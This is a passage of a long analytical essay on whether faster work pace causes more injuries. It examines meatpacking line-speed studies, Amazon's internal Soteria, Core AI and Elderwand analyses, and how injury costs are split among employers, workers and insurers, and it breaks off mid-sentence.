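A plant that speeds up evisceration by a fifth can avoid making anyone work faster by adding a second line further down, buying a machine, lengthening the shift or putting more people on the job. If it does none of these, each worker has to handle a fifth more.

In the poultry study, Harris-Adamson and colleagues surveyed 1,047 workers at 11 plants whose lines ran at 140 to 175 birds a minute. They filmed some of them, fitted a smaller number with muscle sensors, and estimated missing force measurements from workers in the same job. They used these data to calculate the ACGIH hand activity score, on which anything above 1.0 counts as high risk. They report that 81 percent of workers scored above 1.0 in their summary, but 83 percent of the 456 workers with complete data in their detailed results.

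Handling rate predicted the score, but line speed did not. When the researchers divided the workers in each job into thirds by handling rate, the average score rose from 1.1 in the slowest third to 1.2 in the middle and 1.3 in the fastest. When plants were grouped by line speed, the score averaged 1.4 in the slowest group, 1.2 in the middle and 1.4 in the fastest.

The job of hanging live chickens on shackles shows how the two measures come apart.

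| Live hanging (averages) | Plants at 145 birds a minute or less | Plants at 175 birds a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Birds per minute on the hanging line | 149 | 182 |
| Workers per line | 6.1 | 7.8 |
| Birds per minute per worker | 27.8 | 25.7 |
| Risk score | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The faster plants ran the hanging line 22 percent faster but had 28 percent more people on it, so each person hung slightly fewer birds. The averages do not divide exactly because staffing and speed varied from line to line. The score averaged 0.9 among the third of hangers with the lowest handling rates and 1.8 among the third with the highest. The researchers estimate that a hanging line running at 145 birds a minute needs at least seven workers, each handling about 21 birds a minute, to bring the score below 1.0.

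The National Chicken Council, the industry's trade association, publicized the study in a press release titled *Independent Study Finds No Correlation between Poultry Evisceration Line Speed and Worker Safety*. The headline fairly describes the line-speed result. In the release, the Council also acknowledges that a higher handling rate raised the risk and that adding enough workers offset this. Adding workers is therefore crucial to any proposal to relax US line-speed limits, because permission to run faster does not in itself oblige a plant to hire. The department's Food Safety and Inspection Service, in its *Constituent Update* (2025), encouraged all plants to review their worker safety plans, regardless of line speed.

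### The same workers at two speeds

*Swine Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study* (Harris-Adamson, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) measured the same people at two speeds, whereas the poultry study compared different plants, which might have differed in their tools, training or layout. Six pork plants each ran for one week at 1,106 hogs an hour, the court-imposed maximum, and for another at a higher speed under a special trial. The higher speeds averaged 1,232 an hour in three plants and 1,363 in the other three. The researchers randomized the order of the weeks and measured 472 workers in both. A worker's age, build or technique therefore cannot explain a difference between her two scores.

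Overall, speed made almost no difference. The share of workers who scored above 1.0 was 44.7 percent in the slower week and 46.1 percent in the faster week. But at two of the six plants the share changed in opposite directions, even though their faster speeds were nearly identical. At one, which had some of the highest handling rates of the six, it rose from 38 to 64 percent. At the other, which had some of the lowest handling rates and a thorough ergonomics program, it fell from 37 to 22 percent. The other four plants showed no clear change.

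Handling rates explain much of the flat average. Evisceration sped up by 11 percent in one group of plants and 23 percent in the other, but the average handling rate rose by only about 2 to 3 percent in each area of the plants, so most workers worked hardly any faster during the week of higher line speeds. Managers were free to change staffing, and they added people in several areas. The experiment was a good test of what happens when these companies speed up their lines while researchers are watching, but it provides weak evidence about the effects of a faster line with the same staffing.

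Each extra piece handled per minute went with a score about 1 percent higher and with 7 percent higher odds of scoring above 1.0. Among the 128 workers whose scores crossed 1.0 between the two weeks, the odds rose by 28 percent per piece. For someone who handles ten pieces a minute, one more is a 10 percent faster pace, but it went with a score only about 1 percent higher. The researchers recorded each worker for about ten minutes at a time, and such short samples probably blur the relationship.

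Lifting jobs may be more sensitive to pace. At the one plant where people still stacked boxes on pallets by hand, the average lifting index was 19 percent higher in the faster week. Individual workers already scored between 2.1 and 7.2 in the slower week, and the heavy boxes accounted for much of the risk at either speed.

### From the risk score to actual harm

Handling rate and the hand activity score are linked partly because of how the score is calculated. In the earlier example, the same peak force gave a score of 0.89 at an activity level of 4 and 1.34 at level 6. A worker who goes from level 4 to level 6 by handling more pieces therefore moves from acceptable to high risk, regardless of the condition of her wrist. She might offset the increase by using less force or fewer movements on each piece, but a positive result was always likely.

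The score is useful as a measure of risk only because other studies have found that people with high scores fall ill more often. Harris-Adamson and colleagues cite an international cohort in which the rate of carpal tunnel syndrome, relative to the least exposed workers, was 2.0 times as high at a score of 1.0, 2.8 times at 1.5 and 3.2 times at 2.0. If the same relationship held for chicken hangers, going from a score of 0.9 to 1.8 would mean roughly 60 percent more carpal tunnel syndrome. This is a rough extrapolation, and the cohort's confidence intervals are wide (1.1 to 4.1 at a score of 1.0).

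The meat studies did include workers' own reports of pain, and the results conflict. At the poultry plants, 40 percent of workers reported moderate to severe work-related pain in the past year. Neither line speed nor handling rate predicted which workers had it, although a faster handling rate went with a higher score. At the pork plants, 43 percent reported such pain in the arms, hands, shoulders or neck. The odds were 31 percent higher for each extra 100 hogs an hour (95 percent confidence interval 4 to 66 percent), but a faster line did not go with a higher score.

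Neither pain result is strong evidence. The pork plants' workers reported their pain over the previous 12 months, so the researchers could not compare the fast week with the slow one. They had to compare plants instead, but there were only six, and they differed in many other ways. The poultry study also has a timing mismatch, because a worker's handling rate during a visit may differ from her rate over the past year.

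People in pain also leave their jobs. Annual staff turnover at the pork plants averaged 49 percent in 2023, and the researchers concluded that they had probably underestimated pain as a result. If the fastest jobs drive out injured workers soonest, those who remain can look as healthy as people in slower jobs. This is a plausible explanation for why the handling rate did not predict reported pain in poultry, but it is also a convenient one, and the finding should still lower confidence somewhat that cutting the rate would reduce pain.

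### Sales surges, earnings targets and piece-rate pay

Economists have studied pressure that comes from outside the workplace. In *No Pain, No Gain*, David Hummels, Jakob Munch and Chong Xiang used Danish records to follow workers whose employers' exports rose because of changes abroad. These workers worked longer hours and had more injuries, even per hour worked. A 10 percent rise in exports increased women's injury rate by 6.4 percent. Dangerous work could hardly have caused the foreign demand, so this is stronger evidence of causation than any of the surveys. However, a firm with more orders may also run its machines harder and hire new workers, so the result can't be attributed to pace alone.

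Pressure can come from investors too. Caskey and Ozel, in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, found higher injury rates at American companies that only just met or beat analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Heavier workloads and cuts to discretionary spending partly explained the difference. The pattern was stronger where injury claims had less effect on the employer's insurance premiums, as one would expect if managers weigh the cost of injuries against the gain from speed.

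Piece-rate pay, which is pay per item rather than per hour, encourages speed without any target or threat. People who don't mind risk may prefer such jobs, so a simple comparison of injury rates could mislead. In *Performance Pay and Workplace Injury*, Artz and Heywood used American data that followed the same people over time, which let them control for fixed differences in temperament. They still found more injuries among blue-collar workers on performance pay.

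For delivery workers, hurrying can cause crashes as well as strains. Drivers in the Swedish survey had more accidents in both the middle and high bands of algorithmic management. But Nilsson and colleagues counted all work accidents, not just crashes, and excluded the few platform workers who replied, so their results are weak evidence of the risks app-based riders face, who often earn per delivery.

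### How far causation is shown

There is fairly good evidence that handling more pieces puts more strain on a given worker's hands, and that people under more strain develop more disorders. Higher targets therefore probably injure more people, at least in forceful work, and the findings on busy seasons and export surges are consistent with this. But none of these studies randomly assigned different targets to comparable workers and then counted their injuries. The pork plant study came closest to an experiment, but it varied line speed, which barely changed how fast workers moved their hands.

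The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. A company or regulator would need to know the pace elasticity of injury, which is the percentage change in injuries when pace rises by one percent. An elasticity of 1 would mean that working 10 percent faster causes 10 percent more injuries per hour, leaving the risk per parcel unchanged. If the elasticity is above 1, the risk per parcel rises with pace. If it is between 0 and 1, injuries per parcel fall while injuries per worker rise, and a company could truthfully report either trend. The Danish export result implies an elasticity of 0.64 for women, but it measures how injuries respond to exports, not pace. The meat and warehouse studies don't provide a better estimate.

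To estimate the effect of work rate on injury, a researcher would need records of each worker's scans and injuries over many months, in buildings where the target changed for reasons unrelated to safety. Few outsiders have had access to such data. Amazon has both scan and injury records, and has done its own analyses.

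## Amazon's internal studies of speed and injury

Between 2020 and 2022, at least four teams at Amazon studied whether faster work injures more people and reached different answers. Their work became known through testimony in a Washington State case, in which an appeals board overturned the state's safety citations against Amazon. Staff of the Senate HELP Committee found the projects' names in that testimony and asked for the documents. Amazon supplied eight, but no internal messages and nothing that the first team wrote before August 2020. The Committee's *Appendix C* reproduces documents from Amazon, so readers can check many of the figures. Some of those figures undercut the Committee's account as well as Amazon's.

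### Project Soteria and the fall in injuries in 2020

When the pandemic began in March 2020, injuries in Amazon's warehouses fell to about 40 percent below their 2019 level. Amazon set up Project Soteria to find out why and to keep injuries down. The team analyzed the records of about 423,000 workers over 28 weeks, using 42 variables, including the weight each person lifted and the local spread of the virus. Injuries rose with the number of items a worker handled per hour, the total weight lifted and the number of orders at the site.

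The team focused mainly on policies that Amazon could change. In some warehouses, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first writeup for slow work, and more than doubled after a second writeup or a final warning. The team suggested that stress and fear of dismissal caused the increase. It also estimated that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off made a full-time worker 15 percent less likely to report an injury. Amazon had relaxed both policies that March, suspending writeups and allowing unlimited unpaid time off until May. According to the team's model, doing both a week earlier would have cut the probability of injury in that week by 42 percent.

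An effect that large is suspect because it is about the size of the entire fall from 2019, yet the same model also attributed reductions in injuries to social distancing, hiring and changes in first aid. Within a few weeks, Amazon made these changes, stopped monitoring rates and raised pay, so a before-and-after comparison can't reliably separate their effects. The model even estimated that higher pay increased reported injuries. Higher pay is unlikely to cause injuries, so that estimate probably reflects something else that changed at the same time.

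The workforce also became younger. People aged 18 to 24 made up 23 percent of it at the start of the year and about 32 percent by May. Younger workers reported fewer injuries, and the Soteria team itself thought this shift had helped keep the injury rate low.

Some of the decline may also have come from workers reporting fewer of their injuries. In April, Amazon closed its first aid rooms and sent staff to treat people at their workstations. The Soteria team believed that this reduced reports of minor injuries from people who had wanted a break from physical discomfort. The share of injured workers who insisted on seeing a doctor the same day rose from 7.6 to 9.9 percent, which is consistent with minor cases dropping out of the count. But reduced reporting can't explain the whole decline, because the team reported that every measure of injury fell, including the recordable rate, which excludes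 minor cases.

The results on discipline and time off have another weakness, because pain can come before either. A picker with a sore shoulder might slow down, get a writeup and report the injury a week later. Or she might use up her time off resting the shoulder and report the injury when she has none left. In both cases, the data would look much the same even if neither the writeup nor the lack of time off had harmed her. The Soteria team knew the limits of an observational study and proposed a randomized trial.

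### More picks at the same injury rate

The Soteria team asked to keep writeups suspended while it studied them, and it appears to have asked for a trial of more flexible time off. In its August 2020 report, it wrote that leaders had turned down both requests. They wanted ideas that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity". The team had also suggested a milder change, limiting writeups to the slowest three percent of workers. Amazon did this temporarily from that October, though it may not have been acting on the team's suggestion.

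The team then turned the question around and calculated how much output Amazon could get without exceeding a given level of injury. In simplified form, its problem was:

maximize: items per hour × hours worked × number of workers

subject to: predicted likelihood of injury ≤ a chosen ceiling

It could adjust eight quantities, including hours, staffing, writeups, time off and how full the storage bins were. For pickers in robotic warehouses, the best solution raised the rate from 282 items an hour to 341, an increase of 21 percent, with injuries held constant. The Committee could not tell whether these were actual rates or targets. The solution also required seven other changes, including many more writeups, over seven times as much unpaid time off, and full staffing, which the Committee puts at 26 percent above Amazon's normal level.

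The calculation used the existing level of injury as its ceiling, so it does not show that 341 items an hour is safe. The team noted that injuries generally rise with the rate, so the other changes had to offset that rise. One of those changes, more writeups, contradicts the team's own finding that writeups are associated with more injuries.

The data were also poorly suited to the task. They covered January to June 2020, and Amazon had suspended writeups for much of the time that it was offering extra time off. The data therefore included almost no warehouses with both many writeups and abundant time off, so predictions for such warehouses had to be extrapolated. The Committee found no sign that Amazon put the plan into practice. For packers, the team itself judged similar changes unfeasible in three common types of job.

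### Rotating pickers at Kent

The Soteria project led to one trial on the warehouse floor. Starting in April 2021, managers at Kent, the warehouse that Washington's ergonomists measured, limited picking to about three-quarters of a worker's shift by moving pickers to other work. The rate of reported musculoskeletal disorders (MSDs) there fell by 50 percent compared with the first 13 weeks of the year, and Amazon's analysts found the difference from other robotic warehouses statistically significant.

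The halving of one warehouse's injury rate in a quarter is weak evidence that the trial worked, because rates swing widely without any intervention. Over the same weeks, five warehouses outside the trial improved even more, with rates falling by at least 52 percent, while rates at the six worst warehouses rose by at least 123 percent.

The average speed of all pickers at Kent also fell, from 303 items an hour in early April to 261 in early June. If the fall in injuries was real, slower picking rather than rotation might explain part of it. But new recruits, who usually get hurt more often, did a growing share of the picking, so the result might understate the benefit of rotation.

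Amazon's weekly figures do not support the Senate HELP Committee's statement that the pickers ended the trial faster than they began it. In early July the average rate was still only 264, and even the most experienced pickers had slowed from 305 to 277. Their adjusted rate, which allowed for the difficulty of picking from fuller bins, did rise from 307 to about 330, but the adjustment is shaky. Amazon changed its formula in late April, and the adjusted rate dropped from 338 to 307 in one week while the actual rate stayed at 302.

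Even if rotation works, it might only spread the risk around. Amazon's ergonomists pointed out in a later document that moving a picker to another station doesn't make picking less hazardous, and that someone else then has to pick. This concern matters less if damage rises disproportionately with time on the task, or if the other job uses different muscles. The Kent managers had chosen the other jobs partly because they used different muscles.

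### Pauses between robots

In 2022, another Amazon team, Business Intelligence, compared monthly injury rates with monthly productivity from January 2017 to April 2022. In the robotic warehouses that handle small items, the correlation between recordable injuries and the three measures of productivity ranged from 0.69 to 0.76, where 1 is a perfect positive correlation. In the other three types of warehouse, it ranged from −0.15 to 0.28, and the analysts could not explain the difference.

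This evidence is suggestive but weak. The study had only 64 monthly averages for each type of warehouse and didn't adjust for seasons, staff experience or long-run trends. An Amazon witness in the Washington case called the analysis unreliable for reasons like these, and he was right that it can't show causation. Still, the pattern appeared only in robotic warehouses, which fits the earlier evidence that robots narrow workers' range of movements and increase repetition.

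The Soteria team also found more injuries at higher work rates in robotic warehouses. It proposed adding a gap of 10 to 15 seconds between one robot-carried shelving unit and the next. If a picker takes three items from each unit at about 13 seconds an item, a ten-second gap would cut her pick rate by a fifth.

Heather MacDougall, then Amazon's vice president for workplace health and safety, had already asked Core AI, an internal team of economists, engineers and scientists, to audit Soteria. After the proposal for gaps, Amazon asked Core AI for its own analysis, and the result was almost the opposite of Soteria's.

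### Core AI's opposing result

Core AI used Soteria's data on 58 warehouses from May 2020 to March 2022, covering about 10 million picker-days and 14 million stower-days. It counted only recordable injuries, while Soteria had counted all reported injuries. After adjusting for age, sex, length of service and other traits, it found that people working at 250 items an hour had a daily injury rate nearly half that of people working at 100.

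Core AI also tried to get closer to the causal effect of pace on injuries by isolating days when a warehouse was unexpectedly busy or quiet. A surge in orders should make people work faster regardless of their health or skill. Economists call this kind of unexpected change an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes the supposed cause without affecting the outcome in any other way. The table shows Core AI's estimates, converted to the change in recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers a year when pace rises by ten items an hour, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

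| What Core AI compared | Pickers | Stowers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual workers' pace | −0.37 (−0.44 to −0.31) | −0.29 (−0.33 to −0.24) |
| The warehouse's average pace that day | −0.16 (−0.41 to 0.09) | −0.09 (−0.25 to 0.07) |
| Pace on unexpectedly busy or quiet days | −0.13 (−0.58 to 0.31) | −0.12 (−0.36 to 0.13) |

The association is clear only in the top row, which is the comparison most open to bias. In an invented example, half of all pickers are robust, pick 250 items an hour and suffer 4 injuries per 100 workers a year, while the other half pick 200 and suffer 8. Raising everyone's pace by a tenth might raise everyone's injuries by a tenth, but in a comparison of workers, the faster half would still get hurt half as often.

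Core AI's analysts offered this explanation themselves. They called a person's intrinsic likelihood of injury "frailty" and suggested that it was lower in more skilled people. In context, this was mainly a warning against reading the result as cause and effect, although the Committee took it to mean that Core AI was blaming workers for their injuries. The analysts included in their own list of questions whether Amazon could therefore raise the pace safely, and they answered no.

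A fast pace can also filter out frail workers by driving away the people it injures, as may have happened in the poultry plants. Core AI's data had no worker identifiers, so it could not follow workers over time to see who had left or how fast they had been working before an injury.

The same gap in the data hides people who slow down because they hurt. A Pennsylvania worker who injured his shoulder told the Committee that he used to pick 212 items an hour and could now manage 55. If he reports another injury, it counts as evidence that slow work is dangerous. Core AI acknowledged that low rates may precede and accompany injuries. This bias favors Amazon in Core AI's analysis. It also makes Soteria's results harder to interpret, because pickers who slow down in pain make writeups look dangerous.

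Core AI also had data on workers' actual rates but not on their target rates, which a policy on pace would change. Two pickers might both work at 220 items an hour, one comfortably above her target and the other skipping the step stool as she rushes to reach a target of 300. Core AI's analysts conceded that a high target might cause rushing and therefore more injuries per item.

Comparing busy and quiet days avoids some of these problems, since a picker's health does not determine how many orders arrive. It is the best design in any of Amazon's studies, but it has two weaknesses. Output can be unexpectedly high because the goods were light or easy to reach, which makes the work both faster and gentler. The comparison also links pace only to injuries on the same day, so it would miss most of the gradual damage that a permanently higher target could do.

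Its estimates are also very imprecise. Core AI found no statistically significant effect of pace by this method, but that doesn't show that pace has no effect. For a picker who averages 250 items an hour in a warehouse with 8 recordable injuries per 100 workers, ten more items an hour is a 4 percent increase in pace. At the upper end of the interval, injuries would rise by 0.31 per 100 workers, which is also about 4 percent, so the data are consistent with a pace elasticity of 1. They are also consistent with an elasticity of about −1.8, at the lower end.

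Core AI's results on the gaps between robots were mixed. Six extra seconds between robots was associated with about 0.13 fewer recordable injuries a year per 100 pickers and 0.11 more per 100 stowers. Core AI concluded that longer gaps were unlikely to reduce injuries overall and advised against testing them. Yet a trial limited to pickers would have been consistent with these figures, and Core AI's analysts had written that "only a carefully designed experiment" could credibly measure the effect of pace.

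Amazon dropped the trial. Core AI had suggested testing more paid breaks or more flexible time off, but Amazon eventually tested more frequent safety meetings. In 2023 it held them every two weeks instead of every four for workers in their first six months, and concluded that this reduced recordable musculoskeletal disorders. The meetings also give workers a break from the work, so the improvement might come partly from resting.

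### Project Elderwand's limit on picks

While the other teams looked for patterns in injury records, Amazon's ergonomists in Project Elderwand used a digital model of the human body to estimate the compression on a picker's lower back, and added it up over a ten-hour shift. They proposed a limit of 22.5 meganewton-seconds, which is force multiplied by the time it lasts. A picker would reach that limit after 1,690 to 1,940 picks, depending on her posture and whether she used the station's ladder.

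The team chose the upper figure as its limit, which is 216 picks an hour over nine working hours. Pickers in robotic warehouses averaged 2,398 picks a shift in August 2021, or 266 an hour, and some exceeded 3,000 a shift. Both rates in Soteria's calculation, 282 and 341, are well above the limit, as are the targets pickers described to the Committee.

The ergonomists expected the limit to reduce the risk of MSDs by 19.1 percent. That figure is simply the percentage cut in picks:

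(2,398 − 1,940) ÷ 2,398 = 19.1%

It therefore assumes that risk falls in exact proportion to the number of picks, which is a pace elasticity of 1. But in an appendix, the same team estimated that every 100 extra picks per shift raise the risk by 0.7 to 0.9 percent. On that basis, removing 458 picks would lower it by much less:

4.58 × 0.7% to 4.58 × 0.9% = 3.2% to 4.1%

This implies an elasticity of only about 0.2. The team got its 0.7 to 0.9 percent by dividing the extra compression from 100 picks, 0.16 to 0.20 meganewton-seconds, by the limit of 22.5. So this figure assumes that injuries rise in proportion to total compression, and it isn't a measurement of injuries either.

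The two estimates differ because they count different things. Extending the team's line back to zero picks leaves about 19 of the 22.5 meganewton-seconds, presumably because the spine carries the upper body all day whether or not the worker is picking, so cutting picks barely changes the total. On the fatigue account of injury, however, the hardest loads cause most of the damage, and standing contributes little. If nearly all the damage comes from picking, a 19 percent cut in picks would reduce it by about 19 percent, before any healing. The higher estimate is therefore defensible, but not by the calculation the team presented.

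The Senate HELP Committee overstated the danger estimated by the model. It reports that the average number of picks exceeded the recommended compression on the back by up to 41 percent, but in Amazon's document that percentage refers to the excess in the number of picks, not in compression. The team estimated that compression at 2,398 picks was only about 3 to 6 percent above the limit.

To enforce the limit, the team planned to adapt software that offered workers a 30-second break each hour for stretching or breathing exercises. Those breaks had not demonstrably reduced recordable MSDs. The new version would check a picker's rate after 30 minutes and offer a break if it was above 216 picks an hour. Fifteen minutes later it would advise her to slow down, and at the end of the hour it would stop her work until her average fell back to the limit. Someone picking at the usual 266 an hour would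 have to stop for about 11 minutes each hour. Above roughly 3,000 picks a shift, the stops would come every 15 minutes to keep workers from rushing to earn a long rest.

The team proposed a randomized trial in which 25 warehouses would adopt the limit for four months while others carried on as usual. It designed the trial to detect a large reduction in MSDs, about 20 to 25 percent. If the true reduction was 3 or 4 percent, the trial would very probably have missed it, and Amazon might have concluded that slower picking does not help.

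The team began with a smaller test at a single warehouse, planned for August 2022. The test was meant to check for disruption to operations, and the team stated in advance that it would be too small to show any effect on MSDs. Amazon now describes the intervention as "ineffective". An Amazon witness in Washington explained that, for technical reasons, the software could not hold workers to the limit. Amazon did not enforce the limit in any other way, such as by lowering targets. The test therefore showed that this software failed to slow workers down, but left open whether slowing them down would prevent injuries.

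### Amazon's reply

In its published response to the Senate report, Amazon calls Soteria "analytically unsound" and says that it never used the paper. The criticism of the method is largely fair, at least for the pandemic analysis. But Core AI's report covered pace, bin fullness and the gaps between robots, and did not test Soteria's claims about writeups and time off. Austin Nichols, a member of Core AI, disputed the claim about writeups in testimony in October 2023, saying that Soteria had not controlled properly for other causes. Leaders had rejected Soteria's proposals three years earlier, and the surviving record of that decision mentions productivity and delivery times but not flaws in the statistics.

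Amazon also argues that it has found better ways to protect workers' backs. Its software now directs pickers and stowers to shelves between mid-thigh and shoulder height, which Amazon says has reduced cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5 percent. That is slightly more than the 3 to 4 percent reduction that Elderwand's compression model implies for the limit on picks, and it does not have to slow anyone down. If compression is the right measure, Amazon chose the better option. If repetition causes the injuries, as the 19.1 percent estimate assumes, better shelf heights would not be a substitute for a lower rate, though a warehouse could do both.

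Amazon's broadest argument is that its deliveries became faster between 2019 and 2023 while its recordable injury rate in the United States fell by 28 percent. It attributes the faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers and moving them through fewer steps. Since a parcel can arrive sooner without anyone picking faster, delivery speed is a poor measure of how hard people work, and Amazon's argument does not resolve the disagreement between Soteria and Core AI. To resolve it, Amazon would have to compare its injury rates with the number of items each worker handled per hour, which it does not do in its reply.

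## Who pays for an injury, and what each extra item costs

Even if Amazon settled the dispute between its analysts and knew exactly how many injuries each extra item per hour causes, it would still have to decide how many to accept. A company that considers only its own costs will accept more injuries when other people pay part of the cost.

### How an employer chooses a pace

Let q be the number of items that a worker handles in a year. What the employer gains from that worker is

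gain = B(q) − s × C × I(q)

where B(q) is the value of the output after every cost except injuries, I(q) is the expected number of injuries per worker per year, C is the full cost of an injury to everyone, and s is the share of C that the employer bears. Going faster pays until the next item brings in only as much as it costs the employer. Economists call this the first-order condition:

B′(q) = s × C × I′(q)

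The prime marks the change caused by one more item. If the employer bore the whole cost of injuries, s would be 1 and the employer would stop adding items where B′(q) = C × I′(q).

Suppose the next item is worth 3 cents to the employer and adds 10 cents of expected injury cost. An employer that bears a fifth of that cost pays 2 cents and gains 1 cent, so it speeds up, and other people bear the remaining 8 cents. The value of the next item to the employer, B′, normally shrinks as the pace rises, because hurried workers make more mistakes and more of them quit. An employer that bears a smaller share of the injury cost, s, therefore settles on a faster pace. How much faster depends on how quickly B′ shrinks. If mistakes and resignations climb steeply just above the present speed, even a large change in s will barely change the pace.

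The relevant s is the employer's share of the cost of the next injury, which can differ a lot from its average share. A firm may pay a great deal for insurance and still have little reason to slow down if its premium hardly responds to claims. Temporary staff are an extreme case. OSHA's *Adding Inequality to Injury* (2015) notes that the host company controls their work, while the staffing agency's insurance covers their injuries. The company that sets the pace may therefore have an s close to zero for these workers.

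### Where the cost goes

American employers pay for injuries mainly through workers' compensation, a no-fault insurance that covers injured workers' medical bills and part of their lost wages. In return, workers give up the right to sue their employer. Leigh and Marcin estimate in *Workers' Compensation Benefits and Shifting Costs for Occupational Injury and Illness* that American work injuries and illnesses cost $250 billion in 2007. Medical care made up $67 billion. The rest was indirect costs: $110 billion in lost earnings, $29 billion in lost fringe benefits and $43 billion in housework and other unpaid work that people could no longer do.

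| Who paid | Medical costs | Indirect costs | All costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' compensation | 44.5% | 12.0% | 20.7% |
| Workers and their families | 8.7% | 65.2% | 50.0% |
| Private health insurance and other private insurance | 21.2% | 10.2% | 13.2% |
| Federal government | 18.7% | 7.8% | 10.7% |
| State and local government | 7.0% | 4.7% | 5.3% |

Leigh and Marcin conclude that insurance premiums are too low to work as a signal, so the market produces more injuries than it should. OSHA's 2015 report repeats their estimates of each payer's share of injury costs, but people often cite the two as separate findings.

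The 21 percent is a rough guide to the share employers pay for a strained back or shoulder, and it is probably too low. The total includes diseases such as cancers that appear decades after exposure, for which workers' compensation pays almost nothing. Employers also bear uninsured costs, such as accident investigations and colleagues' lost time. The National Safety Council's *Work Injury Costs* puts these at $15.5 billion of the $181.4 billion total for 2024, or about 9 percent. Adding them would raise the employer's share to perhaps 30 percent, though the two totals cover different things. The split among the other payers is partly guesswork, because Leigh and Marcin had no records of who paid the remaining medical bills and assumed that these followed the national pattern of health spending.

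The British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has much newer figures that, unlike either American total, include a monetary value for pain. It estimates that work injuries and new cases of work-related ill health cost £24.6 billion in 2024/25, of which individuals bore £14.5 billion, government £5.4 billion and employers £4.6 billion. The employers' share is 19 percent, close to the American figure.

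That resemblance is mostly a coincidence. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost of an injury that keeps someone off work for a week or more at £45,600, of which £28,300 is lost quality of life. The employer pays £7,800, which is 17 percent of the total but 45 percent of the financial cost. The injured worker gains about £340 financially, on average, because insurance payouts slightly exceed lost income. The worker's loss in Britain is therefore mainly pain and disability, while in the United States it also includes a great deal of money.

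### What injured workers lose

American workers' compensation usually replaces between half and two-thirds of lost wages, after a waiting period of three to seven days, and does not replace fringe benefits. The larger uncompensated loss comes later, when benefits have ended and the worker still earns less than before the injury.

*The Long-Term Effects of Workplace Injury on Labor Market Outcomes* (Dworsky and Powell, 2022) followed Californians who were injured in 2005 and filed claims. Over the next 14 years they lost an average of $920 a quarter, or about $51,000 in all. Their earnings were 19.6 percent below the expected level in the first four years and still 10.9 percent below it in years 10 to 14. The comparison group was workers with minor injuries who missed fewer than four days (Blanton, 2023, *Injured Workers' Lost Income Adds Up to Thousands*), a sensible choice because both groups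 did jobs in which people get hurt. Most of the loss came from people who stopped working altogether, including some who went back for a while but could not continue.

These figures are earnings losses before benefits. In a New Mexico study that OSHA cites, injured workers lost 15 percent of their expected earnings over ten years, and even with benefits their incomes were almost $31,000 lower. HR Dive summarizes a Michigan study in which, with benefits included, the average injured worker received 88 percent of what an uninjured worker would have over ten years. Workers with permanent disabilities or lump-sum settlements received 69 percent.

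All of these studies miss people who never file a claim. OSHA cites several studies in which fewer than 40 percent of eligible workers applied for any benefits. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, later estimated that between half and three-quarters of workers eligible for cash benefits receive them. The two ranges are hard to reconcile, and the true rate probably varies with the injury. A finding from California is more relevant to pace. One-third of workers whose employers had recorded their carpal tunnel syndrome had received no workers' compensation.

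Injuries that develop slowly are easy to lose track of. *Injured Retail Employees Are Being Screwed at Every Turn* (Larson, 2026) describes a 57-year-old supermarket cashier with a sharp pain in his elbow after six years of moving groceries across a scanner. He had no health insurance and could not afford a long leave, and a manager remarked that he might have to quit. If he left without filing a claim, the injury would cost the store little more than hiring a new cashier.

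### Do dangerous jobs already pay more?

Many economists would object that this accounting leaves out wages. If workers know that a job is dangerous and have other offers, an employer must pay more to fill it, and this extra pay is called a compensating wage differential. If it fully covers the worker's expected losses, the employer already bears those losses in advance through payroll, and charging the employer for them again would make the work too slow.

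Economists also use the theory to put a price on risk. In a recent example from a *New York Times* article, lumberjacks who face a one-in-1,000 chance of death each year receive an extra $1,000, which implies that a thousand of them together value one life at $1 million. The blog post *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026) criticizes the example, arguing that there is no evidence that workers demand such premiums.

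The evidence that workers earn extra for dangerous jobs is mixed. Simply comparing pay across jobs can hide a real premium for risk, because people with valuable skills tend to get jobs that are both safer and better paid. It can also show a premium that doesn't exist, if a dangerous industry pays well for some other reason. *Wage Compensation for Dangerous Work Revisited* (Dorman and Hagstrom, 1998) found that measured pay for risk changed dramatically after adjusting for industry. Its strongest finding was that nonunion workers in riskier jobs probably earned less, although its data came from 1982.

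Following the same people from job to job deals with differences in skill but introduces another bias. A worker who moves to a better job may gain both pay and safety, which can look in the data as if employers pay extra for safe work. Sullivan and To (2013), in *Job Dispersion and Compensating Wage Differentials*, argue that this kind of bias can explain why so many studies find weak support for the theory. Lavetti and Schmutte (2018), in *Estimating Compensating Wage Differentials with Endogenous Job Mobility*, reach a similar view using records of every job in Brazil from 2003 to 2010, where the usual methods of following workers made the understatement of extra pay for risk worse. In a review of the field, *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, Lavetti (2023) writes that the estimates have faced "persistent credibility challenges". Employers do sometimes pay extra for risk,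 but we can't assume that the extra pay fully compensates workers.

For pace in particular, one better reason for doubt than the average size of the premium is how much a recruit would need to know to price the risk: the target rate, the injury rate and how one affects the other. Even Amazon's analysts, with millions of days of data, could not agree on whether faster work causes more injuries. Workers do learn from sore shoulders and from colleagues, but they learn late about damage that takes a year to appear.

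Employers' power over wages can also keep pay from rising with risk, because extra pay for risk depends on a credible threat to work elsewhere. Conversable Economist's *Do riskier jobs get correspondingly higher pay* (2021) explains that pay need not track risk closely if workers do not act as though they have comparable outside options. If a warehouse raises its target by a tenth and few people can afford to leave, it does not need to compensate those who stay.

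When people quit over the pace, as some former Amazon workers have done, the employer has to recruit and train replacements, and so bears some of the cost of speed. But high turnover also keeps the workforce new, and new workers know less about the risk and get hurt more. Carrier Management (2024) reports that first-year employees made 35 percent of the workers' compensation claims in an analysis by the insurer Travelers. A worker who leaves after eight months may also bring a damaged tendon to the next employer.

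Even perfect bargaining would not make wages cover the full cost of injuries, because workers have no reason to demand pay for expenses that Medicare or a health insurer will meet. On Leigh and Marcin's figures, insurers and governments pay 29 percent of the total, so full wage compensation would raise s to about 0.7. A wage premium for risk also makes a manager bear the cost of a faster pace only if the premium rises with the pace at that workplace. If warehouse jobs in general pay an extra dollar an hour for risk, a manager who raises the target in one building still pays the same dollar.

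### The injury cost of one more item

The pace elasticity of injury turns I′(q) into something computable. One more item adds elasticity × I ÷ q injuries, so

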